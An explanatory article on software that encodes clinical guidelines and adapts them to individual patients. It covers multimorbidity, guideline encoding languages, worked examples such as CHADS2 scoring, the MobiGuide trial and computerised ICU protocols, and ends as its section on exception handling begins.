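# Decision support that adapts clinical guidelines to individual patients: whether formal plans can handle exceptions safely

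## Why guidelines do not fit every patient

A clinical guideline is a published set of evidence-based recommendations for managing a medical condition, such as diabetes or high blood pressure. Expert panels write guidelines so that a doctor does not have to weigh hundreds of trials before choosing a treatment. For more than twenty years, researchers have been turning guidelines into software that takes the data in a patient's record and shows the doctor which recommendations apply. However, the panels write for a typical patient, and many patients are not typical. The software therefore has to fit the guideline to each patient's test results, other diseases and preferences without causing harm.

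### The basic terms

The usual definition of a guideline comes from *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), a report by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body. It requires that recommendations be based on a systematic review of the evidence and weigh the benefits and harms of the alternatives. The Institute's committee wanted guidelines to help a clinician and a patient decide, rather than dictate one treatment for everybody.

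To act on a guideline, a hospital must decide who does what and when. The result is a care pathway, a timed sequence of care steps derived from guidelines. *Glossary of healthcare pathways* gives the European Pathway Association's definition, which limits a pathway to a well-defined group of patients over a well-defined period. The method it defines includes recording "variances", the points where a patient's care departs from the plan, so people who design pathways expect such departures from the start.

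Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. A simple example is a warning that two drugs clash. More ambitious systems run a whole guideline, which someone must first rewrite in a formal language with fixed terms and rules. If the text advises a drug "unless kidney function is poor", the formal version must specify a laboratory test and a cutoff for poor function. The rewritten guideline is called a computer-interpretable guideline, and an execution engine is the program that runs it on a patient's data and proposes the next step. *A General Framework for the Distributed Management of Exceptions and Comorbidities* (Bottrighi, Piovesan and Terenziani, 2018) describes the engine's job as showing the physician only the paths through the guideline that apply to the patient.

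An exception is a fact about a patient or setting that makes the plan's standard next step wrong or impossible, such as an allergy to the recommended drug or a broken scanner. The people who wrote the plan may have listed the exception in advance or may never have thought of it, and this difference matters a great deal when a program applies the plan.

### What guideline authors take for granted

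Bottrighi and colleagues, who are computer scientists, trace exceptions to three unstated assumptions that expert panels make: the patient has only the disease that the guideline covers, the patient has no rare features or side effects, and the place of treatment has every resource that the guideline calls for. They do not blame the panels, because medical evidence is statistical and describes classes of patients, and no committee could work out every course that a guideline might take in every possible patient.

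The guideline assumption that fails most visibly is that a patient has only one disease. Multimorbidity, the presence of two or more long-term conditions in one patient, is common in old age. *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients* (Boyd, Darer and colleagues, 2005) cites figures from 1999 showing that 48% of people aged 65 or over on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, had at least three chronic conditions, and 21% had five or more. Guidelines fit these patients poorly partly because panels lack the evidence to give firm advice. The trials they rely on often exclude older people and people with other diseases, according to earlier reviews of guidelines cited in the scoping review *Clinical decision-making and care pathways for people with multiple long-term conditions*.

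Bottrighi and colleagues, with help from hospital physicians in Turin, built a case that illustrates the problem of rare features. A patient is being treated for a peptic ulcer and a blood clot in a deep vein, each under its own encoded guideline, when she develops heart failure. Neither guideline has a branch for heart failure, because it is too uncommon in ulcer or clot patients. The physician still has to start treating it soon, perhaps suspending the plans already running. The case also shows how the assumptions overlap, since heart failure is a third disease and its treatment may conflict with the treatments for the other two.

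The scarcest resource may be the doctor's time. *Is 'too much medicine' a guideline‐driven phenomenon?* (Scherer and Burgers, 2024) cites a simulation in which a US primary care physician with 2,500 adult patients would need up to 27 hours per working day to carry out every applicable recommendation.

### One patient, five diseases

To see what would happen if a doctor simply followed the guidelines, Boyd and colleagues invented a 79-year-old woman with five common conditions, all of moderate severity: high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis (worn joints), osteoporosis (fragile bones) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways). They combined the recommendations from the current guideline for each disease into a single treatment plan. To keep the treatment burden low, they chose generic drugs, the fewest daily doses and the option least likely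 to do harm wherever a guideline left a choice, and they used one drug for two diseases where possible.

The plan still included 12 drugs. The woman would take 19 doses a day at five different times from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m., with eight doses at breakfast. She would also take a weekly tablet, after which she would have to sit upright for half an hour. Her 14 non-drug tasks would include checking her feet, protecting her joints and limiting salt and saturated fat in her diet. The drugs would cost her $406.45 a month without insurance.

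Several of the drugs also work against each other, or against one of her other diseases.

| Condition | Drugs in the plan | Possible conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | Hydrochlorothiazide, lisinopril | Hydrochlorothiazide can raise blood sugar and may weaken glyburide |
| Type 2 diabetes | Glyburide, metformin, aspirin, lovastatin | Aspirin with naproxen raises the risk of bleeding; aspirin may weaken lisinopril |
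| Osteoarthritis | Naproxen, omeprazole | Naproxen raises blood pressure and weakens hydrochlorothiazide |
| Osteoporosis | Alendronate, calcium with vitamin D | Calcium may lower the level of alendronate in the blood |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Ipratropium and albuterol inhalers | None known |

Advice about exercise can also conflict. The osteoporosis guideline recommends that the woman do weight-bearing exercise to strengthen her bones, but the diabetes guideline cautions against it if diabetes has badly damaged the nerves in her feet. When recommendations for different conditions contradict each other or cause harm if followed together, the conflict is called an adverse interaction.

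An invented patient cannot show how often real patients come to harm, and no doctor would be likely to prescribe the whole list without a second look. Some of the conflicts are minor. Boyd and colleagues note, for example, that drugs like hydrochlorothiazide probably have only a small effect on blood sugar. They also used their own judgement where the guidelines were vague, so another team would have arrived at a somewhat different list. Even so, each recommendation may be sound for a patient who has only the disease in question, while the combined plan is bad. A program that ran the five guidelines side by side, with no knowledge of how they interact, would produce that combined plan.

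### How far guidelines now account for multimorbidity

In 2005 the guidelines gave a doctor little help with such a patient. Of the nine that Boyd's team reviewed, four addressed older people with several diseases, and none discussed the total burden of treatment. Two recent reviews suggest that guidelines have improved since then, but only superficially.

Tseng, Brar and colleagues (2025), in *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?*, split 18 Canadian guidelines on 14 common diseases into 2,509 recommendations and checked what each contained. In 72% of them, the only disease mentioned was the guideline's own. An equal share had no information on age, sex, gender or ethnicity, and 66% named no health outcome, whether benefit or harm. Even the diabetes guideline, which had the highest average score on a standard quality checklist, specified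 an age group in only 32 of its more than 600 recommendations, so poor workmanship does not explain these gaps. The guidelines date from 2012 to 2018, so they are older than the review's publication year suggests.

*Making clinical guidelines work for people with multiple long term conditions* (Pretorius, Bartle and colleagues, 2026) examined 56 guidelines, the latest from April 2024, issued by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which sets national standards for most of the UK. All but one gave some advice on managing the main disease alongside a particular second one. Only 11 (20%) explicitly mentioned multiple long-term conditions, four of them by referring readers to NICE's separate guideline on multimorbidity, and none had a section on the subject. The guidelines covered 379 (9%) of the 4,256 possible pairings of a guideline's disease with another condition.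 They covered 30% of pairings in which both conditions affect the same organ system and 7% of the rest.

The 9% figure is less bad than it sounds, because many pairs of diseases do not affect each other's treatment. Pretorius and colleagues do not argue that every guideline should cover every pair. Whether a program can use the existing advice may matter more. The NICE guideline on thyroid disease gives a lower starting dose of levothyroxine, 25 to 50 micrograms a day, for adults who are 65 or over or have a history of heart disease. A programmer can turn that into a rule in a few minutes. The guideline on blood clots includes advice to "take into account comorbidities" when offering drugs that prevent clotting. An experienced doctor may find that a useful reminder, but it is too vague for an execution engine to run.

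Writing guidance for every combination of diseases is impractical. The NICE review started from a list of 60 long-term conditions, which form 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples. Boyd's patient has five diseases, and 60 conditions form about 5.5 million sets of five. Scherer and Burgers expect that a guideline covering all combinations could run to thousands of pages. Panels can do better by starting with the common combinations. Blozik, van den Bussche and colleagues (2013), in *Epidemiological strategies for adapting clinical practice guidelines*, cite German data in which three-way combinations of six conditions covered nearly half of older people with multimorbidity. Guidance for those combinations would be a large gain, but it would still leave out more than half of these patients.

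Software looks attractive because it could, in principle, work out the conflicts for each patient as they arise, without guidance written in advance for every combination of conditions. Researchers have built several such systems, but in 2022 Aramrat, Choksomngam and colleagues judged in *Advancing multimorbidity management in primary care* that they were still a long way from use in clinics.

### Two opposite errors

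A system that applies guidelines to individuals can err by following the plan when the patient is an exception. A program would make this error if it recommended all 12 drugs to Boyd's patient without comment. The system can also err by departing from the plan when the patient is not an exception, which denies the patient a treatment that would have helped.

Wrongly departing from a guideline draws less attention, perhaps because it doesn't produce a striking list of pills, but guidelines exist to prevent this error. According to the Institute of Medicine, the US Congress created a federal agency for guideline work in 1989 partly out of frustration at how widely medical practice varied and at evidence that some services had little or no value. Every needless departure brings back some of that variation. The diabetes guideline in Boyd's review, for example, allowed looser blood sugar control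 in older people and in people with a limited life expectancy, who may not live long enough to benefit from strict control. That may well be right for a frail woman of 79. But if a fit woman of 66, with perhaps twenty years ahead of her, is given the same latitude, she runs a higher risk of the eye and kidney damage that strict control is meant to prevent.

The two errors pull against each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 patients are exceptions at some step of a plan, and that a program recognises 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. It will miss 5 exceptions and take 95 ordinary patients off a plan that suited them. A stricter test for exceptions would shrink the 95 and swell the 5. More generally, if *p* is the share of patients who are exceptions, *m* the share of exceptions that the program misses, and *f* the share of ordinary patients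 that it wrongly flags, the expected harm per patient is

*p* × *m* × (harm of wrongly following) + (1 − *p*) × *f* × (harm of wrongly departing).

The best setting depends on all of these quantities, which differ from step to step. Missing a dangerous drug combination is far worse than delaying a routine eye test unnecessarily. A single figure for how often a system "agrees with the guideline" is therefore a poor measure of its safety, because a system with a high figure can make few errors or many as serious as the missed drug combination.

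Payment can also affect how doctors treat patients who do not fit a guideline. When Boyd and colleagues wrote, US insurers were starting to base part of doctors' pay on how closely their care matched standards for single diseases. They warned that patients who could not or should not meet a standard might become "medical hot potatoes", since keeping them would lower a doctor's score. Software whose success was measured by adherence to guidelines would have the same bias against these patients.

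### What handling exceptions safely would require

A formal plan can handle exceptions safely only if someone or something notices the exception, the response is right, and a person can catch mistakes.

Detecting a conflict requires both the relevant patient data and a rule that uses it. In Boyd's case, the conflict over exercise exists only if the woman has nerve damage in her feet. If her record does not mention the damage, an execution engine will recommend weight-bearing exercise without flagging a conflict, however well the rule is written. The same happens if the record mentions the damage but nobody wrote the rule.

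Choosing the correct response is a separate problem, and the medical answer is often unsettled. Switching to exercise that spares her feet gives up some of the benefit to her bones. Whether protecting her feet or her bones matters more depends on how advanced each disease is and on what she wants. Doctors make such adjustments every day, yet Boyd and colleagues write that "best practices for making these adjustments remain undefined". A programmer may therefore find no agreed response to encode. Blozik and colleagues want guidelines to cover far more combinations of disease, but they still leave the setting of priorities to the individual patient and doctor.

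The remaining safeguard is a person who checks the recommendations, and US law already relies on it. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the conditions under which decision support falls outside the rules for medical devices. One condition is that the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. Software can meet this condition even if the doctor never does the review. Boyd's patient shows why a doctor may not have time for it. Her treatment plan would not easily fit into a fifteen-minute visit, even before anyone checked where each recommendation came from.

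## How a written guideline becomes a plan for one patient

Before software can produce a recommendation for a doctor to check, a team has to put the guideline into a form the software can use. The team extracts the recommendations from the guideline's text and decides what each term means. It then writes the recommendations in a formal language, either as separate rules or as a network of tasks and decisions, and links every term to a place in the health record. After that, the execution engine can run on a patient's data. Researchers have tried to automate parts of this work, and the scoping review *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* lists 26 studies on encoding alone.

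### One recommendation from start to finish

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that lets blood clots form in the heart and raises the risk of stroke up to fivefold. Anticoagulants such as warfarin cut that risk by about 60% but make bleeding more likely. Antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin cut it by about 20%. Doctors have guidelines for choosing between the two kinds of drug. *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2013) describes a program, built for a randomised trial, to help Dutch general practitioners make this choice. At the time, only about half of patients were getting the recommended treatment.

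The Dutch guideline relies on CHADS2, a score that estimates a patient's risk of stroke. In plain words, the team's rule runs as follows.

1. Look for a contraindication to anticoagulants, which is a reason not to give them. If the record contains one, recommend an antiplatelet drug and go to step 4.
2. Otherwise, calculate the score. Give 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over. Give 2 points for a previous stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a brief "mini-stroke").
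3. If the score is 2 or more, recommend an anticoagulant. If it is 0 or 1, recommend an antiplatelet drug.
4. Compare the recommended drug with what the patient takes now, and show the doctor a message that depends on the result.

This rule dates from 2013 and is not current treatment advice, but it is short enough to work through by hand. The example below applies it to two invented patients, both with atrial fibrillation.

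| | Woman, 76 | Man, 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Contraindication in the record | None | None |
| Heart failure | 0 | 0 |
| High blood pressure | 1 | 0 |
| Age 75 or over | 1 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 1 |
| Previous stroke or mini-stroke | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | **2** | **1** |
| Recommended drug | Anticoagulant | Antiplatelet |
| Current drug | Aspirin | Warfarin |
| Message | Stop aspirin, start an anticoagulant | Stop warfarin, start an antiplatelet drug |

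Under the same rule, one doctor should start an anticoagulant and the other should stop one. As with the nerve damage in Boyd's patient, a missing entry changes the result. If the woman's doctor never recorded her high blood pressure, she scores 1 and the program does not flag her aspirin.

Linking the rule to real records was harder than writing it. Dutch general practitioners record diagnoses with a standard set of codes, in which K90 means stroke. Arts and colleagues found that stroke diagnoses in existing records were often incomplete or inaccurate. K90 also does not distinguish strokes caused by a clot from strokes caused by bleeding, although a past clot is a reason to prescribe an anticoagulant and a past bleed in the brain is a reason not to. The team therefore designed the program to show the doctor a question about the type of stroke when it finds K90, store the answer and then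 run the whole rule.

When the doctor opens a patient's record, adds a laboratory result, changes a drug or updates the list of diagnoses, the software sends the patient's diagnoses, current drugs and last 12 months of laboratory results to a server. The engine there runs the rule and may return one of 11 messages. The message's title appears in a thin bar at the side of the screen. It is red when new, orange if the doctor has left it unanswered since an earlier visit, and green once the treatment matches the guideline. The doctor can check the reasoning by opening the message, which shows the findings that led to the advice and a link to background information.

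Arts and colleagues suspected that doctors departed from the guideline mainly because they had too much to keep track of. Visits lasted ten minutes, and Dutch general practice had about a hundred guidelines, a tenth of which changed each year. When a patient turns 75 and develops diabetes, their score rises by two points, and a busy doctor may not notice that the recommended drug has changed. A program that recalculates the score whenever the record changes seems well suited to preventing this kind of lapse.

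### Languages for encoding guidelines

The stroke rule is a single decision. Many guidelines also contain sequences of tests, waiting periods and treatments that last for months, and the formal languages differ in how much of this they can express.

Arden Syntax, one of the oldest languages for writing clinical rules, stores each decision as a separate module. A module names the event that activates it, the data it needs, the condition to test and the action to take. The atrial fibrillation rule would fit this format easily. The weak point is the link to the patient record. Each request for data sits between curly braces, in whatever form the local database requires, so a hospital with a different database must rewrite it. Programmers call this the "curly braces problem", and *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* (Anani, Chen and colleagues,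 2014) attributes it to the lack of a standard format for patient data.

PROforma and GLIF (the Guideline Interchange Format) represent a guideline as a network of tasks, with links that fix their order. This describes a course of care better than a set of separate modules does, because a doctor can see where the patient is in the sequence. *The TESTMED Project Experience* (Marrella, Mecella and colleagues, 2018) describes the use of PROforma to encode a chest pain guideline for an emergency department in Rome. The network begins with questions about where the pain is, what it feels like, whether it spreads and what other symptoms the patient has. Each answer carries points, such as 3 for a crushing pain and −1 for a stabbing one. A total of 4 or more indicates a medium to high probability of angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart). The system then proposes a heart tracing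 and blood tests, a repeat of some of them after four hours, and a decision on whether to admit the patient.

PROforma and GLIF overlap a good deal, but PROforma lets an author list the arguments for and against each option in a decision, while GLIF's designers focused more on sharing guidelines between institutions. Marrella and colleagues describe many such networks as rigid, flowchart-like structures, and count the effort of adapting them to a particular hospital among the main barriers to their use.

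Asbru is a language that represents a guideline as a set of plans carried out over time. Besides its steps, a plan can include intentions, such as keeping a patient's blood glucose within a range, and limits on when each step may start and finish. The author can also specify the conditions for starting, suspending, resuming, aborting or completing the plan. If-then rules can imitate some of this, but the programmer has to keep track of what has already happened and for how long. Asbru's engine does that automatically, which makes the language attractive for long-term diseases and for plans that may be interrupted.

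The current approach combines two standards from HL7, an international standards body for health data. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a common format for health records, and Clinical Quality Language is for writing criteria that refer to data in that format. A developer can therefore, in principle, write "age 75 or over and a diagnosis of diabetes" once and run it in any hospital whose records use FHIR. HL7's *Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2024) explains how to represent a whole guideline this way.

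| Language | Basic unit | Best suited to | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden Syntax | One decision | Alerts and reminders | Links to data differ by hospital |
| PROforma, GLIF | Network of tasks and decisions | Sequences of tests and choices | Networks can be rigid and costly to adapt |
| Asbru | Plan with goals, timing and conditions | Care over weeks or months | Encoding takes much expert effort |
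| Clinical Quality Language with FHIR | Criteria over standard record data | Sharing between record systems | Records must follow the standard and use agreed codes |

The choice of language may matter less than the table suggests, because even a plan written in the most expressive language has to match terms such as "stroke" to the patient's record. *Computer-Interpretable Clinical Practice Guidelines* (online 2018), a review whose references stop around 2006, found no dominant system and named agreement on a shared vocabulary as the major challenge. More than a decade after the review's latest references, Marrella and colleagues still found no dominant language.

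### Where encoding breaks

Anani and colleagues, working in Stockholm, tested how much of a real set of criteria they could encode. They chose the criteria for thrombolysis, which dissolves the clot in some strokes but can cause dangerous bleeding in the wrong patient. A stroke research team gave them a list of 19 contraindications. One author interviewed a stroke physician at length about what the entries meant, and Anani's group then wrote the entries in the Guideline Definition Language, a rule language for health records that follow the openEHR standard.

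One contraindication, a score above 25 on a standard scale of stroke severity, took a lot of work to encode even though the criterion is simple. The rule that sets the contraindication to "true" above that threshold is only two lines long. But the public library of data templates had none for this scale, so the team created one and wrote 58 rules to calculate the score. The contraindications themselves took 16 rules, and another sample of the guideline took 6. The team also linked its terms to 51 codes in three medical vocabularies to recognise diagnoses and drugs.

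Five of the 19 contraindications defeated them:

- unclear stroke symptoms;
- symptoms that suggest a cause other than stroke, or recovery within 30 minutes;
- a scan showing a "major" stroke that covers more than 30% of the area supplied by one large brain artery;
- blood pressure above 185/110 despite two attempts to lower it with injections;
- ongoing or recent severe bleeding.

The program checks 14 of the 19 reasons for withholding a dangerous drug. The team left out the other five because each contained a vague word, such as "unclear" or "major", or lacked a time limit, such as how far apart the two injections should be or how many days ago counts as "recent". The physician explained what these entries meant to him, but the team decided that several experts would have to agree. That seems right, but if such a program were used at the bedside and reported only that it had found no contraindication,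 a hurried doctor could easily assume it had checked all 19.

The 14 successes also contain judgements that are easy to overlook. "Severe heart failure" is as vague as "severe bleeding", but the team encoded it by having the rule look for a matching diagnosis code, so whoever enters the code decides what counts as severe. Another rule turns the advice to give oxygen when saturation falls below 95% into an entry for oxygen through a nasal tube, although the criterion as the team listed it does not mention a method. Neither choice looks unreasonable, but a doctor who sees only the recommendation cannot tell which parts came from the guideline and which from the programmers.

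To test the rules, Anani and colleagues wrote a program that generated 49 mock patients, using one real case as a guide to realistic values. The software's results matched a manual check in every case. This is good evidence that the rules work as intended, but it reveals little about how they would handle real records, in which entries are missing or contradict each other. The team also points out that stroke guidelines are easier to encode than many others because much of their advice already has an if-then form.

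Arts and colleagues ran into similar trouble in the Netherlands. The doctors' record system had no code for bleeding at the back of the eye, so the team had to fit the rule to the available data. The guideline also listed severe kidney failure and liver failure without test cutoffs, so the team set its own.

A cutoff like this can decide the treatment. Suppose two teams encode the same guideline, but one defines severe kidney failure as filtering less than 30 millilitres of blood a minute and the other as less than 15. If the 76-year-old woman's kidneys filter 25 millilitres a minute (all these numbers are invented), the first team's program finds a contraindication and recommends aspirin, while the second team's recommends an anticoagulant.

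Missing codes also weaken Arts and colleagues' argument that a contraindication cannot justify ignoring the program's advice. They reason that the program already checks for contraindications, so the doctor only needs to update the record. That works for a diagnosis that has a code. But if a patient has bled at the back of the eye, the doctor has a sound medical reason to reject the advice and no way to record it where the rule would find it.

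HL7's remedy is to have guideline authors and programmers work at the same time. Usually, each hospital has translated guidelines into software itself after publication, which repeats the work and can introduce errors and inconsistencies. A programmer who works with the panel during drafting can ask what "severe" means while the people who chose the word can still answer. This should remove a lot of accidental vagueness. It will help less where the panel was vague on purpose, because the evidence gave no basis for a cutoff or because the members wanted the doctor to judge. In those cases, adding a number would make the guideline easier for software to apply but no more correct.

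### Adding the patient's preferences and circumstances

Even a well-encoded guideline describes a class of patients. Marrella and colleagues describe what it leaves out as three layers between the guideline and the treatment: the doctor's general medical knowledge, the hospital's resources and habits, and the facts about the individual patient. The atrial fibrillation program uses only clinical facts about the patient. MobiGuide, which a European research project built for patients with long-term conditions, also uses information about what patients want and how they live.

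*MobiGuide* (Peleg, Shahar and colleagues, 2017) describes two stages of adaptation. First, clinicians and programmers extend the encoded guideline with situations that its authors did not consider, such as a "semi-routine" daily schedule, and specify how care should change in each. The plan is still the same for every patient until the first visit, when the doctor and patient decide which events in the patient's life should activate those situations. For example, a patient with high blood pressure may choose "holiday" as the trigger for the semi-routine schedule. When he reports a holiday on his phone, he gets reminders to measure his blood pressure twice a day.

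Some preferences affect only details, such as the hour of a reminder. Others decide which branch of the guideline the patient follows. For the choice between warfarin, aspirin and dabigatran (a newer anticoagulant), the system asks the patient to put a value on different states of health. It then calculates which drug offers the most quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts each year of life according to how good the patient considers it. For each drug, the calculation has the form

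expected quality-adjusted life years = sum over health states of (expected years in the state × the patient's value for that state).

An invented example shows how this can change the advice. Over the next ten years, a patient taking drug X can expect 0.5 years of disability after a stroke. Drug Y reduces that to 0.3 years but requires regular blood tests throughout. The patient values a year in full health at 1 and a year of disability at 0.5, so drug X is worth 9.5 + 0.25 = 9.75 years in full health. If he barely minds the tests and values a year with them at 0.995, drug Y is worth about 9.80 and is the better choice. If he dislikes them more and values that year at 0.98, drug Y is worth about 9.66 and drug X is better. Two people with identical records can thus get different recommendations for a good reason. But the result depends on a difference of 0.015 in a number that few people have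 thought about, so the doctor's conversation with the patient matters at least as much as the arithmetic. In MobiGuide, the doctor makes the final selection.

The plans are written in Asbru. The Picard engine runs them on a central server, with access to the whole guideline and the patient's history, and sends the patient's phone the part that currently applies. The phone can then work alone until it detects a pattern that calls for a different plan. For example, a woman with gestational diabetes, which develops during pregnancy, starts by measuring her blood glucose four times a day. After a month of good readings, she needs to do so on only two days a week. Two high readings within a week prompt further questions about her diet and may lead the system to recommend insulin to her doctor.

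In 2015, the MobiGuide project tried the system on ten patients with atrial fibrillation in Italy and 20 women with gestational diabetes in Spain, one of whom dropped out. *Assessment of a Personalized and Distributed Patient Guidance System* (Peleg, Shahar and colleagues, 2017) reports how closely the rest followed their measurement plans. The women made 87% of the glucose measurements when the plan called for four a day, and took 82% of the blood pressure readings. The Italian patients, who were older, made 65% of the recommended heart tracings and 75% of the blood pressure readings. For glucose, 247 earlier patients at the same hospital as the women scored 87% under a somewhat different calculation that counted extra measurements. The MobiGuide women scored 101% under that calculation.

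Doctors changed the diagnosis, and therefore the treatment, of two of the ten Italian patients. One woman had complained for years of an irregular heartbeat that never appeared during monitoring in hospital. Tracings made at home revealed a rhythm disorder that was not atrial fibrillation. In Spain, ten women started insulin after the system recommended it, two of them earlier than they otherwise would have. Patients liked the system, and most said it made them feel safer. Its effect on quality of life was unclear because most of the Italian patients improved on a general questionnaire but got worse on one designed for atrial fibrillation.

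These results are encouraging for home monitoring but are weak evidence for personalised plans. The trial had no control group, and Peleg and colleagues accept that sensors and reminders alone might have produced some of the benefits. The changed diagnoses, for example, came from a portable heart monitor. The special situations barely altered anyone's care. For the women with diabetes, they changed only the times of reminders. For the Italian patients, the main effect was an extra blood pressure reading on semi-routine days, and patients took only 3% of the readings due on those days. Software faults also made reminders unreliable, except those for heart tracings, which further limited what the trial could show.

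One claimed effect on doctors also looks doubtful. Peleg and colleagues conclude that clinicians in both countries looked at patients' data on significantly more days than the planned visits required. The difference is clear in Italy, where clinicians looked at every patient's data on at least twice as many days as expected. But for the 19 Spanish women, the table shows more days than planned for seven, fewer for seven and the same number for five. Some of the Spanish doctors read the data on the women's own phones, which the table does not include, so they may have looked more often than it shows, but the published numbers do not establish this.

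The plans took considerable effort to build. The diabetes plan alone needed 300 basic concepts, 124 patterns over time and 69 conditions, and the team had to interview busy clinicians about situations that no guideline covers. Among patients' other diseases, the system handled only high blood pressure explicitly. For the rest, it mostly reminded patients to take their drugs.

### Calculating each step from measurements

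Alan Morris, a physician at the University of Utah, has spent decades on a different way of fitting care to the individual. His group writes protocols that leave almost nothing to interpretation, and a computer applies them to the patient's latest measurements. According to Clemmer, Weaver and colleagues (2012), these "eProtocols" began on a mainframe at one hospital in Salt Lake City and grew into web-based tools that clinicians use internationally. The best-known ones control mechanical ventilation and insulin in intensive care, where new measurements arrive often and the next step may be a small change to a setting or dose.

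*Development and implementation of explicit computerized protocols for mechanical ventilation in children* distinguishes ordinary protocols from explicit ones. An ordinary protocol guides decisions but is often too imprecise to determine what to do at the bedside, so clinicians apply it differently. An explicit protocol is detailed enough for different clinicians to give the same patient the same treatment. Its rules may start from a simple condition, such as a blood oxygen saturation below 88%, but patients have so many measurements, in so many combinations, that only a computer can apply all the rules.

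In *Enabling a learning healthcare system with automated computer protocols*, Morris, Stagg and colleagues want tools that lead different clinicians to the same action when they have the same data about a patient. Morris argues that this does not conflict with personal care. In an abstract for the *2023 MCBK global meeting*, a conference on computable medical knowledge, he complains that most decision support lacks detail, so clinicians have to supply the missing logic themselves and introduce their own biases.

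In ordinary care, treatment depends on the patient's measurements and on which clinician is on duty. An explicit protocol removes only the variation that comes from the clinician. It applies one rule to everybody, but patients with different measurements can still get different treatments, and a patient's treatment changes from hour to hour as the measurements do. If clinicians differ mostly through habit and fatigue, patients lose nothing when that variation is removed.

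Clinicians usually follow these protocols. In *A replicable method for blood glucose control in critically Ill patients*, Morris, Orme and colleagues report that clinicians followed between 91% and 98% of the insulin protocol's recommendations. The rate was similar outside research. After Intermountain Healthcare, a hospital group, built the insulin rules into its ordinary record system, intensive care staff at seven hospitals followed 92% of about 109,000 recommendations, compared with 95% of about 21,000 for the research version. These rates suggest that the advice usually made sense to bedside staff.

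Glucose control also improved. The share of readings within the target range rose from 28% with a paper protocol to 42% with the computerised one, and average blood glucose fell from 134 to 116 milligrams per decilitre. Staff did nearly everything the computerised protocol advised, yet 58% of readings were still outside the target range, so consistent treatment evidently does not guarantee the intended result. We also cannot tell from glucose readings whether more patients survived. Using a protocol can keep treatment directed at a target more reliably than a tired doctor would, even if the target is wrong.

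The main objection to Morris's argument is that *x* can leave out relevant differences between patients. Two patients with the same measurements get the same treatment, even if they differ in ways that nobody measured or entered. Suppose a nurse has just stopped a patient's tube feeding before a scan, and the insulin protocol has no input for feeding. The last glucose reading is still high, so the protocol recommends a dose that suited the patient an hour ago but may now push her blood glucose dangerously low. The nurse's *f*ᵢ is better than the protocol's *f* here because it uses information that is not in *x*. Variation between clinicians therefore comes partly from such information as well as from bias.

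The same difficulty can arise from how people work together. *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care* examined a protocol for taking intensive care patients off ventilators. The record system's version of the protocol was inflexible, did not fit how clinicians thought about the task, and captured nothing about how they collaborated. Staff who had followed the protocol had to do extra work to get credit for it in the system. The study recommends better automation rather than less, including software that predicts which patients are ready to come off the ventilator and coordinates the steps between staff.

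Morris can fairly reply that any input that matters can be added to the protocol. If a programmer added a field for tube feeding, the protocol would use what the nurse knows for every patient on every shift. MobiGuide's designers similarly let patients report a dental appointment, which carries a risk of bleeding, as an event. But until someone thinks to add an input, the plan depends on a person at the bedside to notice what is missing.

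## How a running plan handles exceptions

In 1990 the Institute of Medicine asked guideline authors to identify exceptions to their recommendations, so that they left room for clinical judgement, patients' preferences and the equipment and staff available. A doctor can keep these exceptions in mind and apply them when they become relevant, but an execution engine needs instructions that specify when to check for an exception, how to respond, and what to do with the plan already running.

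### Sorting exceptions by timing and response

*Knowledge-Based Support to the Treatment of Exceptions in Computer Interpretable Clinical Guidelines* (Bottrighi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2016) sorts exceptions by two properties. "Pre-locability" means the plan's authors can say in advance at which step the exception would occur. "Pre-plannability" means they can decide the response in advance. An exception can have either property without the other, which gives four combinations.

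The four examples below concern a child receiving chemotherapy for Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The two with a known response come from Spanish research described later in this section, and the other two are hypothetical.

| | Response known in advance | Response not known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| **Step known in advance** | A scheduled check shows that the tumour has shrunk but not disappeared. The plan adds 14 radiotherapy sessions. | The same check reveals a mass that does not look like Hodgkin's disease. |
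| **Step not known in advance** | The child develops a fever. The plan adds an antibiotic. | The child has a severe reaction that nobody has linked to these drugs. |

The plan handles the partly shrunken tumour with an ordinary branch, and some people would not call it an exception. The fever is harder to handle because the engine must check for it throughout treatment. When nobody knows in advance how to respond to a problem, an engine that only follows stored instructions can at most detect it and hand the decision to a doctor.

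An engine can test for a foreseen exception, which is one that the plan's authors listed, and alert a doctor. For example, the authors may have foreseen that a check could reveal a second kind of tumour, even if they could not say how to treat it. The engine has no specific test for an unforeseen exception, which is one that the authors did not list.

Researchers use the terms "predictable" and "unpredictable" exception loosely. *An Approach for Representing and Managing Medical Exceptions in Care Pathways* (Sánchez-Garzón, Fdez-Olivares and Castillo, 2013) calls an exception unpredictable if the guideline does not specify how to manage it, but later counts two exceptions with no specified response as predictable.

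Earlier schemes differ mainly in what happens after someone finds an exception. Peleg, Somekh and Dori (2009) also separate exceptions that occur at a known point from those that do not, but their method is for describing exceptions and, as Sánchez-Garzón and colleagues point out, includes no way to recover from one or return to the normal plan. Grando, Peleg and Glasspool (2010) keep the later stages of a plan as goals and fill in the steps once the patient's condition is clearer, which leaves less to undo when something goes wrong.

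Sánchez-Garzón, Fdez-Olivares and Castillo object in *Monitoring, Repair and Replanning Techniques to support Exception Handling* that clinicians then cannot see the whole treatment in advance, which makes it harder to reserve staff and equipment. They also doubt that predefined rules, which Quaglini and colleagues used in 2001, are enough when an exception changes large parts of a plan.

### Trigger rules

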